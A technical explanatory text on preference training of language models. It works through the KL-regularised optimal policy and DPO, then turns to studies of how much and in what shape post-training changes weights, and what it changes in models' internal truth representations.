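PPO and GRPO approach their goal in small steps, but there is also a formula for the goal itself. Among all possible models, the one with the highest average reward after the KL penalty is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all answers add up to one. To see why, solve this equation for r and put the result into the objective, which becomes

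β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the model being trained. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

Suppose only two answers are possible and β is 0.5:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Reward | 0 | 1 |
| exp(r/β) | 1 | 7.39 |
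| Product | 0.70 | 2.22 |
| Best probability | 0.24 | 0.76 |

Z is 0.70 + 2.22 = 2.92, and dividing each product by Z gives the last row. The average reward is 0.76 and the KL divergence from the reference is 0.45, so the objective is 0.76 − 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.54. A model that always gave answer B would get the full reward of 1, but its KL divergence would be 1.20 and its objective only 0.40.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes β as the setting that controls how freely the optimiser can increase reward. In the example, a β of 2 would raise the probability of answer B only to 0.41, while a β of 0.1 would raise it to 0.9999.

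The formula multiplies existing probabilities, so it favours good answers that the reference model could already write. If the reference model writes an answer only once in a billion times, with β = 0.5 its reward has to be about 10 points higher than that of the usual answer before the two become equally likely. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap that large would mean that raters almost unanimously preferred the rare answer. Developers can shift the probabilities further by updating the reference model. *DeepSeekMath*'s iterative version of GRPO replaces it with the current model at the start of each round. In the two-answer example, a second round with the same rewards would raise the probability of answer B from 0.76 to 0.96.

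Nobody can compute π* directly for a real model, because Z is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to use the formula without computing Z. Solved for the reward, it becomes

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Any reward can therefore be written in terms of a model's own probabilities. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and Z is the same for both, so it cancels. In the example, the difference is

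0.5 log(0.76/0.3) − 0.5 log(0.24/0.7) = 0.46 + 0.54 = 1

which is the reward difference the example started with. The language model can thus take the place of the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on the Bradley-Terry loss, where y_w is the answer the rater preferred and y_l is the other one:

m = β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) )

L = −log σ(m)

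The margin m measures how much more the model favours the preferred answer than the reference model does. In the gradient, every token in the preferred answer has a coefficient of βσ(−m), and every token in the other answer has a coefficient of −βσ(−m). At the start, the model and the reference are identical, so m is 0 and the coefficients are β/2 and −β/2. Their size falls to 0.27β when the model ranks the pair correctly with a margin of 1, and rises to 0.73β when the margin is −1. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model produce degenerate text.

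DPO needs no separate reward model or value model, and the model doesn't have to generate text during training. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found it at least as good as RLHF with PPO.

The equivalence with RLHF holds only if the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula and there are enough of them. If raters compare answers A and B many times and choose B in 73 per cent of cases, the pushes balance at a margin of 1, where the model's probability of B is 0.76. But if the data contain only one comparison, and B won it, there is no opposing push. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so with enough training A's probability approaches zero whatever the value of β. A reward model trained on the same single comparison has a similar problem, but it also learns from comparisons of other answers, and the KL penalty still applies in the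 reinforcement learning step.

The loss also depends only on the difference between the two answers, so it can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the other answer's likelihood falls even more. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists several variants. IPO limits overfitting to one-sided preferences, KTO learns from single answers that people mark as good or bad, SimPO works without a reference model, and ORPO combines preference training with SFT.

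The methods fit into the general update formula as follows:

| Method | Source of the answers | Coefficient c for a token |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Example answers | 1 |
| Rejection sampling | The model's own answers | 1 in good answers, 0 in others |
| PPO | The model's own answers | ρₜA, or 0 after clipping |
| GRPO | Groups of the model's own answers | A + β(k − 1), divided by the answer's length |
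| DPO | A fixed set of pairs | βσ(−m) in the preferred answer, −βσ(−m) in the other |

DPO's fixed data may be a disadvantage, because the model soon stops writing answers like those in the pairs. *DeepSeekMath* tested the effect of fresh answers with rejection sampling, which is SFT on the model's own correct answers. At first, answers from the original model worked about as well as fresh answers from the current model, when the two models were still similar. Later in training, fresh answers were clearly better. The test used a 1.3-billion-parameter model and only mathematics questions, so it is indirect evidence about DPO.

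### Where the rewards come from now

DPO became popular with open developers in late 2023, once they found that it needed a lower learning rate, and stayed so through 2024. According to Lambert, methods based on reinforcement learning have since won out despite being harder to run, for reasons that researchers don't fully understand. He divides current practice after pretraining into three parts:

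- SFT, mainly for the format of answers and the basic ability to follow instructions
- training on human preferences, mainly for style and other qualities that are hard to specify
- reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check the answer

In the third part, a program compares a mathematical result with the known solution or runs the model's code on tests. People don't judge the answers, but they still choose the problems and decide what counts as correct. This part has driven most of the recent growth in computation. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1, the model that made the method famous, took 147,000 processor hours, about 5 per cent of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model. Lambert expects the share of computation used for training after pretraining to keep rising.

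AI judges extend the method to questions without a checkable answer. A developer writes or generates a rubric, a list of criteria such as "recommends seeing a doctor if symptoms persist". *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how a language model then judges the response on each criterion separately and a program combines the verdicts into one reward. The separate verdicts are easier to inspect than a single score from a reward model, but the reward depends heavily on the judge.

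*Rubricon* (2026), for example, trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B with rewards from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which scored the answers against automatically generated rubrics. At every point checked, the model did better on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, than one trained with rubrics from the strongest competing method. Experts wrote HealthBench's rubrics, but the same Gemini model applied them. The comparison between the two training methods is still fair because Gemini judged both models, but part of the improvement during training could come from learning Gemini's scoring biases.

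AI judges can also choose between pairs of answers in place of people, with a written set of principles as the only human input. Companies publish little about how they combine these sources. The reward is a single number that scales the gradients of the answer's tokens, so a given reward has the same effect on the weights whether a person or a program assigned it.

### Preference training for masked diffusion models

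All the methods above need the probability of an answer, or at least of each token in it. Masked diffusion models such as LLaDA can only estimate these probabilities, because they can fill in the tokens in many orders. *Efficient and Stable Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that an exact calculation would have to cover every possible order. Even if the model fills in one token at a time, it can complete a ten-token answer in about 3.6 million orders.

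*LLaDA 1.5* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts DPO by replacing each log-probability with the lower bound that LLaDA's pretraining loss provides. The program estimates the bound for an answer by averaging this loss over several random maskings of the answer.

DPO's margin m combines four such estimates, one for each of the two answers under the current model and one for each under the reference model. All four are noisy because some masks hide harder words than others.

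The noise also makes the loss too high on average. If the true margin is 0, the loss should be 0.69. If the estimate is 2 half of the time and −2 the other half, the average margin is still right, but the average loss is 1.13, because lowering the margin by 2 raises the loss more than raising the margin by 2 reduces it. Zhu and colleagues proved that this distortion shrinks as the variance of the margin estimate falls. They reduced the variance by using more masks for each estimate, drawing a new masking rate for every mask, and using the same masks for the current model and the reference model. A hard mask then lowers both models' estimates, so most of its effect cancels in the difference.

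| Masks per estimate | Different masking rates | Shared masks | Variance of the margin | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 44.0 | 80.1 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 1 | Yes | 7.3 | 81.4 | 48.2 |
| 4 | 4 | Yes | 2.2 | 82.8 | 51.2 |
| 8 | 8 | Yes | 1.0 | 83.3 | 52.4 |
| 4 | 4 | No | 2,183.7 | 82.0 | 47.0 |

Separate masks made the variance about a thousand times larger, yet the mathematics score fell by less than a point, and the score on Arena-Hard, a test of how well answers match human preferences, rose from 13.9 to 15.6. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this is because separate masks show the model more varied data. Another possible explanation is that the margin affects DPO's gradient only through σ(−m), which always lies between 0 and 1, so even a very large error in m can at most remove a pair's influence or give it full weight. Zhu and colleagues found that separate masks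 made the loss about 20,000 times as noisy but the gradient only about four times as noisy.

The final model, LLaDA 1.5, trained for one pass on 350,000 pairs with eight masks per estimate. Its score rose from 78.6 to 83.3 on GSM8K, from 49.4 to 52.4 on HumanEval and from 62.2 to 66.2 on IFEval, a test of following instructions. Using eight masks takes about eight times as much computation as using one, but the whole preference stage used less than 0.5 per cent as much as pretraining. The team selected data with a reward model and replaced some answers with outputs from more advanced language models, so the gains may come partly from imitating those models.

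Reinforcement learning is harder to adapt, because it needs probabilities for new answers throughout training. *Diffusion-State Policy Optimization for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a shortcut used by an early method, diffu-GRPO. The method hides the entire answer and a random part of the prompt, runs the model once, and adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. This is fast, but it treats the tokens as independent. *GDSD* (2026) notes that this shortcut does worse than methods based on the lower bound.

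A third approach records the path the model took to write the answer. The program can compute the probability of that path exactly by multiplying the probabilities of its steps, so the policy gradient needs no bound. *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) shows that each step involves choosing both which positions to fill and which tokens to put there. Including the choice of positions in the gradient greatly improved results. It also lets training change the order in which a diffusion model writes its answer, whereas that order is fixed in an ordinary next-word model.

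## How much do the weights change at each later stage?

If a developer releases a model's weights from before and after a training stage, anyone can subtract one set from the other and measure the difference, ΔW. Its size is usually given as the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. Dividing this by the norm of the original weights gives the change as a percentage. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, calculated it for thirteen pairs of released next-word models, including these:

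| Model | Training between the two versions | Change in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | SFT | 9.8% |
| OLMo 2 1B | DPO | 0.4% |
| OLMo 2 1B | Reinforcement learning | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | From base model to chat model | 1.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | From base model to chat model | 8.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | From base model to chat model | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | Further training on code | 92% |
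| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Further training on mathematics | 156% |

SFT made nearly all of the change to OLMo 2's weights after pretraining. DPO on preference pairs and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards added very little. *GRRR* (2026) also found that SFT made the larger change in every model that went through SFT and then reinforcement learning.

The code and mathematics specialists trained on far more data than the chat models, and the change in their weights was about as large as the weights themselves. The cosine between their old and new weights, which is 1 when both point in the same direction, was only 0.20 to 0.60, compared with at least 0.99 for the chat models.

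The size of an update depends heavily on the learning rate and the number of steps. When Altaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on code, training for 680 steps gave an update with a norm of 6.3, and training for 1,820 steps gave 10.1. With 2.7 times as many steps, the update was 1.6 times as large, close to the square root of 2.7. A sum of steps in random directions grows at this rate, so the result fits the earlier observation that the gradient from any one batch is mostly noise.

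By the same rule, the DPO update should be about 7.2 times smaller than the SFT update, because DPO used a quarter of the learning rate and ran for 570 steps instead of 1,840. The actual update was 7.6 times smaller. Much of the difference in size may therefore come from the lower learning rates and shorter runs that developers choose for DPO.

### Strong directions and a long tail

Two updates of the same size can have very different shapes. Any matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one matrices:

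ΔW = σ₁u₁ᵀv₁ + σ₂u₂ᵀv₂ + …

Each uᵢ is an input direction and each vᵢ is an output direction, all of length one. The input directions are at right angles to each other, and so are the output directions. If the layer's input is u₁, the update adds σ₁v₁ to the layer's output. The strengths σᵢ are called singular values, and σ₁ is the largest.

One way to describe the shape is to count the singular values that are not negligible. Another is the stable rank:

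stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁²

A matrix with four singular values of 1 has a stable rank of 4. If the values are 3, 1, 1 and 1, the stable rank is 12/9 ≈ 1.33, although the matrix still has four independent directions.

Altaf compared both measures with their values for random matrices. These are the averages for Qwen2.5-0.5B, with the first two measures given as percentages of the highest possible rank:

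| Matrix | Singular values above 1% of the largest | Stable rank | Share of squared size in the strongest direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT update | 97.3% | 9.7% | 4.2% |
| DPO update | 96.6% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| Pretrained weights | 97.6% | 17.8% | 2.2% |
| Random matrix | 99.6% | 43.6% | 0.6% |

The SFT update looks almost like random noise by the simple count, but it is 4.5 times as concentrated as noise by stable rank. The two measures differ because the update has a few strong directions and many weak ones. This explains how full fine-tuning can change a matrix in far more directions than LoRA allows, as Biderman and colleagues found, while a few of those directions stand out.

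All thirteen released pairs had this kind of shape, and so did the difference between two unrelated models. The main release of the OLMo 2 1B base model was not the version that SFT started from, and the two sets of weights had a cosine of zero. The difference between them had a stable rank of 7.7 per cent, almost the same as the real SFT update's 8.0 per cent.

### Training with nothing to learn

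To test whether the shape depends on what a model learns, Altaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on 10,000 instruction examples, and separately on the same number of tokens of Wikipedia text and of Python code. The stable ranks were 9.7, 9.3 and 9.4 per cent. On a second model, SmolLM2-360M, the kind of text made more difference, but the stable rank for instruction data was between those for Wikipedia and code. Wikipedia articles with their words in random order gave the most concentrated updates on both models, a result Altaf cannot explain.

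The test for preference training used 10,000 pairs of answers ranked by an AI system. Altaf trained one copy of the model on these pairs with DPO as usual. For another copy, Altaf swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of the pairs, so that on average there was no preference to learn. On new pairs, the normally trained model favoured the better answer 65 per cent of the time, and a second run with different data reached 74 per cent. The model trained with swapped labels favoured the better answer 51 per cent of the time, about what guessing would give.

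The two updates nevertheless had the same size and nearly the same shape, with stable ranks of 5.3 and 5.5 per cent. DPO's update formula makes this plausible, because swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a pair reverses the signs of the pair's coefficients but, at the start of training, leaves the outer products unchanged. The signs determine which answers become more likely, but measures of size and shape don't depend on them.

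The updates did differ in direction. The cosine between the two normal DPO updates was 0.084, while the cosine between the second normal update and the swapped one was only 0.001. Two random updates would have a cosine of almost zero, so 0.084 is a real similarity, although the normal runs shared 16 per cent of their pairs. The experiment covers one small model and one run with swapped labels, and larger models or stronger preference training might have a clearer effect on the shape.

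### A random update of the same size

Some researchers have used rank to judge how deep the effects of later training go. Wu and colleagues (2025) measured the effective rank of whole weight matrices before and after it:

effective rank = exp(−Σ qᵢ log qᵢ), with qᵢ = σᵢ / Σⱼσⱼ

This measure equals the number of directions if all singular values are the same, and it is lower if they are uneven. The researchers found that it barely changed in the models they examined. They took this as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that this training mostly teaches a style of answering.

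Altaf repeated the measurement on Qwen3-0.6B and then added random numbers to the base model's weights, scaled so that each matrix changed by as much as it had in the real training. GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, showed the effect:

| Model | GSM8K score | Change in effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.5 | – |
| With the real update (the chat model) | 64.5 | 0.13% |
| With a random update | 4.1 | 0.50% |
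| With the real singular values but random directions | 5.8 | 0.48% |

A second random update gave a score of 4.8. The base and chat models used different prompts, each suited to its model, but that difference can't explain a fall of more than 50 points.

The effective rank changes little because a small update can't move the large singular values far. Each singular value of W + ΔW differs from the corresponding one of W by at most the largest singular value of ΔW. So an unchanged effective rank doesn't mean that training was superficial, or even that the model still works. We also can't judge these things from the update's own singular values, because the last row of the table shows that the real update and the ruinous one had the same values.

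Predictions of ordinary text are also a poor guide. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better. On Wikipedia articles, the base model's perplexity was 18.1. The random update raised it to 33.1, and the real one raised it to 50.1 because the chat model no longer predicts plain web text well.

A very small update can also have a large effect. Lin, Fang and Yan studied reinforcement learning with checkable rewards on Qwen3-0.6B in *Steepest Paths First* (2026). Before this training, they used the model's own answers to find the direction in weight space where a small step changes its output probabilities most. About one weight in 100,000 accounts for half of the squared length of this direction.

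Lin and colleagues then moved the weights a distance of 0.025 along this direction. Accuracy on new mathematics problems rose by 13.8 percentage points, and the answers became 4.2 times as long. Altaf's SFT update for a model of similar size was about 400 times as large. Lin and colleagues took the step length from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, so they did not find the whole change without rewards. But the experiment shows how much behaviour can depend on a tiny part of an update.

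Applying more of the real update does not always raise scores either. When Altaf shrank Qwen3-0.6B's post-training update by about a quarter, its GSM8K score rose from 62.3 to 65.8, though the test settings differed slightly. Its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 25.9 to 22.9, which could be due to chance.

### Does reinforcement learning change only a few weights?

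Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared released models before and after reinforcement learning, a term they use for preference methods such as DPO as well. They found that this training changed only about 5 to 30 per cent of the weights. Some of their results were:

| Model and method | Feedback | Weights unchanged |
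|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, DPO | Preferences | 81.4% |
| Tulu 3 70B, DPO | Preferences | 95.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, KTO | Preferences | 81.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, SimPO | Preferences | 86.5% |
| Eurus-2 7B, PRIME | Checkable answers | 77.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, GRPO | Checkable answers | 86.0% |

SFT left only 6 to 15 per cent of the weights unchanged. The weights that reinforcement learning did change were spread over almost all matrices, and the rank of the updates was over 99 per cent of the maximum.

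Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that this training changes a small subnetwork and leaves the other weights as they were. They then trained the same models again with DPO and PRIME, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The resulting models were nearly identical to those from the first training and scored slightly better on tests.

### What bf16 rounding hides

The models in this comparison were stored in bf16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits. Between 1/64 and 1/32, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.000122 apart. A weight near 0.02 might be stored as 0.02002, and the next value up is 0.02014. The stored value changes only when the exact weight passes the halfway point, 0.000061 away.

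Reinforcement learning often uses a learning rate of about 0.000003, and under Adam a weight typically moves by no more than this per step. Changing the stored value would take about 20 such steps in the same direction, and it usually takes more because many steps are smaller or go the other way.

Whether the small steps are kept depends on the software. Most training programs keep a precise 32-bit copy of the weights, where small steps add up, and round it to bf16 for each computation. If a program stores only the bf16 weights, it rounds every small step away. In Altaf's first fine-tuning runs, which stored only bf16 weights, 77 to 98 per cent of the weights never changed. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that such training needs a higher learning rate to make up for the lost steps.

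Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured weight changes in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters during GRPO training on mathematics problems with checkable answers. At each step, about 99 per cent of the weights had a non-zero gradient, but about 99 per cent kept the same bf16 value. As a rule of thumb, a step changes a weight's bf16 value only if it is larger than the weight's magnitude divided by 256. At a learning rate of 0.000003, a single step is therefore too small to change any weight with a magnitude above about 0.0008, and 95 to 98 per cent of the weights in these models are larger than that.

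Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, looked at the same steps in several number formats. In a GRPO run with a 30-billion-parameter model, the share of weights that changed from one step to the next was:

| Number format | Weights changed per step |
|---|---|
| 32-bit | 99.5% |
| FP16 (11 significant binary digits) | 2.4% |
| bf16 (8 significant binary digits) | 0.6% |
| FP8 (an 8-bit format) | 0.07% |

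Researchers found that at least 98 per cent of bf16 weights stayed unchanged at each step in models with 8 to 671 billion parameters. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports that fewer than 1 per cent changed at each step through almost all of an 800-step run at a learning rate of 0.000001.

Large reinforcement learning systems often generate answers on separate machines, which need the new weights after every update. Miahi and Belilovsky sent only the changed bf16 values, which cut each transfer for a 7-billion-parameter model from 14 gigabytes to 140 megabytes without losing any information.

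These measurements contradict the idea that most weights receive no gradient. They also make the retraining experiment less surprising, because it froze weights whose stored values would hardly have changed anyway. And they explain part of the contrast with SFT, which usually has a higher learning rate. At Altaf's SFT learning rate of 0.00002, a weight near 0.02 reaches a new stored value after only about three steps in one direction.

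Learning rates may not fully explain how many weights change. Mukherjee and colleagues found that SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91 per cent of the weights unchanged, while DPO left only 8 per cent unchanged in Zephyr, a model trained on answers unlike its own. They therefore believe that the source of the answers matters more than the method. Text to which a model already assigns high probability produces small errors and so small gradients, but this can't explain the difference alone, because Adam cancels the gradients' overall scale. The gradients from a model's own answers would also have to be less consistent from step to step. Some of these comparisons used published models, whose learning rates may have differed as well.

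All the step-by-step measurements in this part come from training with checkable rewards. The evidence for preference training comes from comparing finished models. Altaf compared OLMo 2's weights before and after each stage, counting them as unchanged only if their bf16 values were exactly equal. DPO left 39 per cent of the weights unchanged, and reinforcement learning left 52 per cent unchanged. Rounding could account for many of the weak directions in these two updates. Only 13 per cent of the directions in the DPO update, and 3 per cent in the reinforcement learning update, were stronger than anything that simulated rounding errors produced.

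### Where the visible changes fall

Zhu and colleagues, in *The Path Not Taken*, agree that rounding makes the updates look sparse but argue that it doesn't explain which weights visibly change. They first corrected the count by Mukherjee and colleagues, who had treated weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Near 0.0005, neighbouring bf16 numbers are only 0.0000038 apart, so a weight could move to a different stored value and still count as unchanged.

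When the test for change adjusts to the size of each weight, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards left 36 to 92 per cent of weights unchanged, and SFT left 0.6 to 18.8 per cent. The gap is still wide, but reinforcement learning did change most weights in some models. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning changed fewer bf16 weights than SFT, whichever algorithm developers used. It found most of the changes in the middle layers, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues had found them spread evenly.

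Zhu and colleagues then compared five versions of one 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained with different data and algorithms. For each pair, they calculated what share of the weights that had changed in at least one version had changed in both. In one middle block, this share was about 58 per cent, compared with about 43 per cent expected by chance. The changes formed stripes along certain rows and columns of the weight matrices.

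Their explanation starts from how much an update Δ changes the model's answers. For a small update,

KL ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ

where KL is the divergence between the old and new answer probabilities, and the matrix F, called the Fisher information, describes how sensitive those probabilities are to each direction in weight space. Reinforcement learning on a model's own answers keeps the KL divergence of each step small. Within that limit, the weights can move far only in directions that hardly affect the answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore expect most of the update to avoid the pretrained model's most sensitive directions.

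F is too large to compute for such models, so as a substitute they rebuilt each weight matrix from only its strongest singular directions and marked the positions of the largest entries. They call the weights at these positions principal weights. Reinforcement learning changed fewer principal weights, and more of the smallest weights, than expected by chance. Versions of Llama 3 8B trained on preferences with DPO and SimPO showed the same pattern.

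Rounding alone could produce some of this pattern, because large weights need a larger change to alter their stored values. Removing small weights from the principal set strengthened the avoidance, but the remaining weights were larger, so rounding was more likely to hide their changes.

Zhu and colleagues rearranged parts of two layers without changing the model's outputs, then trained the model. In those layers, the weights that changed overlapped with those that changed in an ordinary run only as much as expected by chance, while the overlap stayed high in other layers. So the pattern depends on the pretrained matrices and not only on the task. However, rearranging a matrix also changes which positions hold large weights, so the result fits both explanations.

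Their training experiments are better evidence because they don't rely on counting visible changes. When they trained only the small and non-principal weights, about 70 per cent of the total, the model followed nearly the same course as in ordinary reinforcement learning and reached a similar accuracy. Training only the principal half of the weights worked worst of the selections they tried. They also tested PiSSA, a version of LoRA that starts from the strongest singular directions. It was no better than ordinary LoRA, and at high learning rates it often collapsed early.

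Sensitive directions still matter for what the model learns. Lin and colleagues split the update from 40 steps of GRPO into its component along six very sensitive directions and everything else. The first part alone gave about 60 per cent of the gain in accuracy, and adding the second recovered nearly all of the rest. Yet in the first training step, the six directions contained only about 0.01 per cent of the update's squared size. So most of an update can lie away from the sensitive directions, as Zhu and colleagues expect, while a tiny component along them has much of the early effect.

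Rounding almost hid this result. When Lin and colleagues removed the six directions in 32-bit numbers and then rounded the weights to bf16, accuracy fell to near its level before training, which made the rest of the update look useless. They could see what the rest contributed only after they chose bf16 values that corrected for the rounding.

### Do SFT and reinforcement learning rotate the weights differently?

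Training can turn a weight matrix's singular directions or change its singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along those directions. Researchers measure the turning by calculating the angles between the strongest directions before and after training. In Zhu and colleagues' comparisons, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards turned these directions very little and left the singular values nearly the same. SFT turned them much more and also changed the singular values. The DPO and SimPO models resembled the models trained with checkable rewards.

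In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) found no such difference. They trained Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen-2.5-7B on a card game in which the model must combine four numbers to make 24, first with SFT and then with PPO and a checkable reward. The singular values hardly changed in either stage. The strongest directions in one first-layer matrix turned by 25 to 30 degrees, and the curves for SFT and reinforcement learning overlapped.

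The comparison may not be fair. Jin and colleagues define the angles relative to the base model, and their reinforcement learning started from the SFT model. If the published curves follow that definition, the reinforcement learning curve includes all the rotation from SFT, and it would match the SFT curve even if reinforcement learning added almost no rotation.

The size of the updates could explain much of the difference that Zhu and colleagues found. For the strongest k directions of a matrix,

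sin θ ≤ (largest singular value of ΔW) / (σₖ − σₖ₊₁)

where θ is the largest angle of rotation and the σs are singular values of the original matrix. A smaller update leaves less room for rotation, whatever the training method. Zhu and colleagues did include one pair of models with similar mathematical ability, but matching ability doesn't make the updates equally large.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation*, found that the size of the update was the main factor in whether the leading singular directions stayed stable across a range of models, including the masked-word model BERT. After ordinary fine-tuning of BERT, they replaced its leading singular directions but kept the new singular values. Performance hardly changed when they used the pretrained directions, whereas random ones caused a clear drop. In some other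 cases the directions stayed stable despite large updates, because the updates pointed along directions that were already strong.

*GRRR* found no clear geometric difference between SFT and reinforcement learning when one followed the other, but the two stages rotated the weights in nearly unrelated directions. Two random rotations in so many dimensions would also be nearly unrelated, so the cosine between the two stages' rotations has to be compared with a random baseline. Together, these results give little support to the claim that reinforcement learning always rotates weight matrices less than SFT. A convincing test would have to compare updates of the same size from the same starting model.

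### LoRA updates under SFT and reinforcement learning

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*. They trained eight models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems using LoRA, which confines the whole update to a low-rank product. They used a rank of 16 for every method and tried four learning rates.

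They measured the update's effective rank and how quickly its own directions turned during training. This rotation is different from the one above, which concerns the whole weight matrix. To find the cause of any difference, they went from SFT to GRPO in stages:

| Method | Answers | Coefficient | Effective rank at moderate learning rates | Rotation at low learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Reference solutions | 1 | Rises after about 25 steps | Slower |
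| Rejection sampling | The model's own | 1 if correct, otherwise 0 | Rises after about 25 steps | Slower |
| Rejection sampling with a baseline | The model's own | Reward minus the group average | Falls | Faster |
| GRPO | The model's own, newly generated | Reward minus the group average, with clipping | Falls | Faster |

Using the model's own answers made little difference to either measure, even when the answers were generated during training. Liu and colleagues saw a change when they subtracted the group's average reward. With GRPO, the effective rank fell at every learning rate they tried.

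In the earlier example of four answers with only one correct, subtracting the baseline changes the coefficients from 1, 0, 0 and 0 to 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. The answers all respond to the same prompt, so their gradients share a component. After the subtraction, the coefficients add up to zero, so this component cancels and only the differences between the gradients remain.

In Liu and colleagues' simplified mathematical model, fitting the data concentrates the update in a few directions, while noise in the gradients spreads it over more. Subtracting the baseline weakens the spreading more than it weakens the fitting, so the update's effective rank falls. The subtraction also removes the shared component that had kept successive steps pointing the same way, so the update's directions change faster.

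These experiments all used checkable answers, but something similar may happen in preference training, because DPO's opposite coefficients for the preferred and rejected answers also cancel much of what the two answers share. Altaf's DPO updates were more concentrated than the SFT updates, although they came from full fine-tuning with a lower learning rate and fewer steps.

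## What does feedback training change inside the model?

The size and shape of a weight update reveal little about what it does, so researchers also compare the vectors a model computes before and after training. Most studies compare a base model with the finished chat model made from it. The chat model has usually gone through SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning, so a difference between the two may not come from human feedback. Comparing models released after each stage gives better evidence, as do experiments that apply DPO alone.

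### Facts before and after

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They also tested versions that other developers had trained from the same base models using only SFT. To find where the models store facts, they used a variant of causal tracing that relies on false statements instead of added noise. They gave the model a false statement, "The city of Seattle is in France", and replaced one vector from that run with the matching vector from a run on a true statement, "The city of Paris is in France". They then measured how much the replacement raised the probability of "TRUE" relative to "FALSE".

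Replacing a vector in this way is called patching. If patching makes the model accept the false statement, the answer depends on information in the vector at that layer and position.

In every version, the places that mattered were the city, the country and the last token. Across seven sets of statements, the maps for the Llama base model and the two later models had correlations of about 0.98 or more. The correlations for Mistral were nearly as high, except in one test where the SFT model called most false statements true. The maps look somewhat more alike than they are because Du and colleagues set every value in the lower half of the range to zero before comparing them, so many places agree only because both values are zero. Individual places still differed by up to half of the scale.

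Researchers patched vectors between a base model and the same model after further training. Patching from the base model into the later one nearly always worked, but patching in the other direction often failed. The further training therefore seems to keep the old way of representing a fact and add new ones that the base model can't use.

### The direction for truth

A model's vectors can also show whether it treats a statement as true. Du and colleagues took the vectors at the last token of many true and false statements and subtracted one average from the other:

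t = (average vector for true statements) − (average vector for false statements)

If the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), the direction t would be (2, 0). Adding t to the vector of a false statement should make the model more likely to answer "TRUE", and subtracting it from the vector of a true statement should do the opposite. The dot product of t with a new statement's vector also gives a simple test, called a probe, of whether the model treats that statement as true.

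The directions from the base, SFT and chat models were very similar. A probe built from the Llama base model classified the chat model's vectors for statements about cities with 95.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 94.7 per cent for the chat model's own probe. On five other sets of statements, the two probes' accuracies were within four percentage points. The base model's direction also changed the chat model's answers about as effectively as the chat model's own direction.

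A model can represent the truth and still answer wrongly. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested six base models and their chat versions on negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Probes could separate true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several base models gave answers that didn't reflect this distinction. Their chat versions answered much better. The later training had changed how the models used information they already represented.

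The change can also go the wrong way. Laubrock asked the same models whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes could again tell the two apart, but the answers were poor, and on average they became worse after training. For OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5, the developers had released a version after every stage. The scores of two of these models on textbook summaries, where zero means guessing and negative values mean that the model tends to get it backwards, were:

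| Model | Base | After SFT | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.12 | −0.50 | −0.44 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.43 | −0.04 | −0.04 |

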